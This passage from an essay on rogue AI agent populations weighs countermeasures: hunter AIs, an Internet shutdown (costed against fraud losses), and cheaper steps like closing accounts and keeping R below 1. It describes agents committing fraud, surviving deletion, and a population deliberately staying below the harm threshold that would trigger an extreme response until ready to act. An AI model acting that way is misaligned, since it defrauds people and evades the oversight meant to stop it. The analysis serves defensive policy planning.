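The last option is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. Some could spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power it needs, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin". Others could hunt down its copies and delete them. He thinks this approach is relatively more likely to work, partly because the hunters could use whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to rely on stolen resources. But nobody has built such a system for this purpose. It would have to be independent enough to win but controllable enough for people to stop it afterwards. If they couldn't, they might have two populations to remove.

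Vermeer concludes that none of these tools is likely to be reliable, and that governments should concentrate on prevention and on planning together before a crisis. But his assumptions are too pessimistic for weak agents. He often doubts a measure because a very clever AI might find another route through the network or repair its own systems, which weak agents might be unable to do. An agent that rents access to a remote model would stop working as soon as it lost its connection, though it could restart from its files when the connection returned.

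#### Would a nuisance ever justify this?

No government would shut down the Internet to get rid of a population of agents that was only a nuisance. METR's illustrative population steals a few hundred million dollars a year. The world economy produces roughly $110 trillion a year, or $300 billion a day. If a shutdown stopped only a tenth of that, one day would cost $30 billion, as much as 150 years of fraud at $200 million a year. People would also die because emergency services failed, and some copies would probably survive.

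Vermeer agrees that the three options make sense only against a likely, imminent and catastrophic threat. Agents could therefore do a wide range of serious harm without provoking an extreme response. A population that understood this could try to stay within that range until it was ready to act. Weak agents might stay within it by accident, because they never became good at anything more harmful than fraud.

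The damage a population of agents does now may be a poor guide to how dangerous it could become. Governments that wait for proof that it can take over may act only once people depend on it, but treating every outbreak of fraud as the start of a takeover will do more harm than the agents. Governments would need to watch for signs of new abilities, such as coordinating across rival groups, earning trusted positions or surviving without outside suppliers.

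Governments don't have to settle this dispute before cheaper measures can begin. Closing accounts, checking payments, repairing software and disconnecting infected homes are worthwhile even if the agents never do anything worse than steal. These measures don't have to remove every copy, as long as people keep R below 1 even after the population has become too small to make the news.
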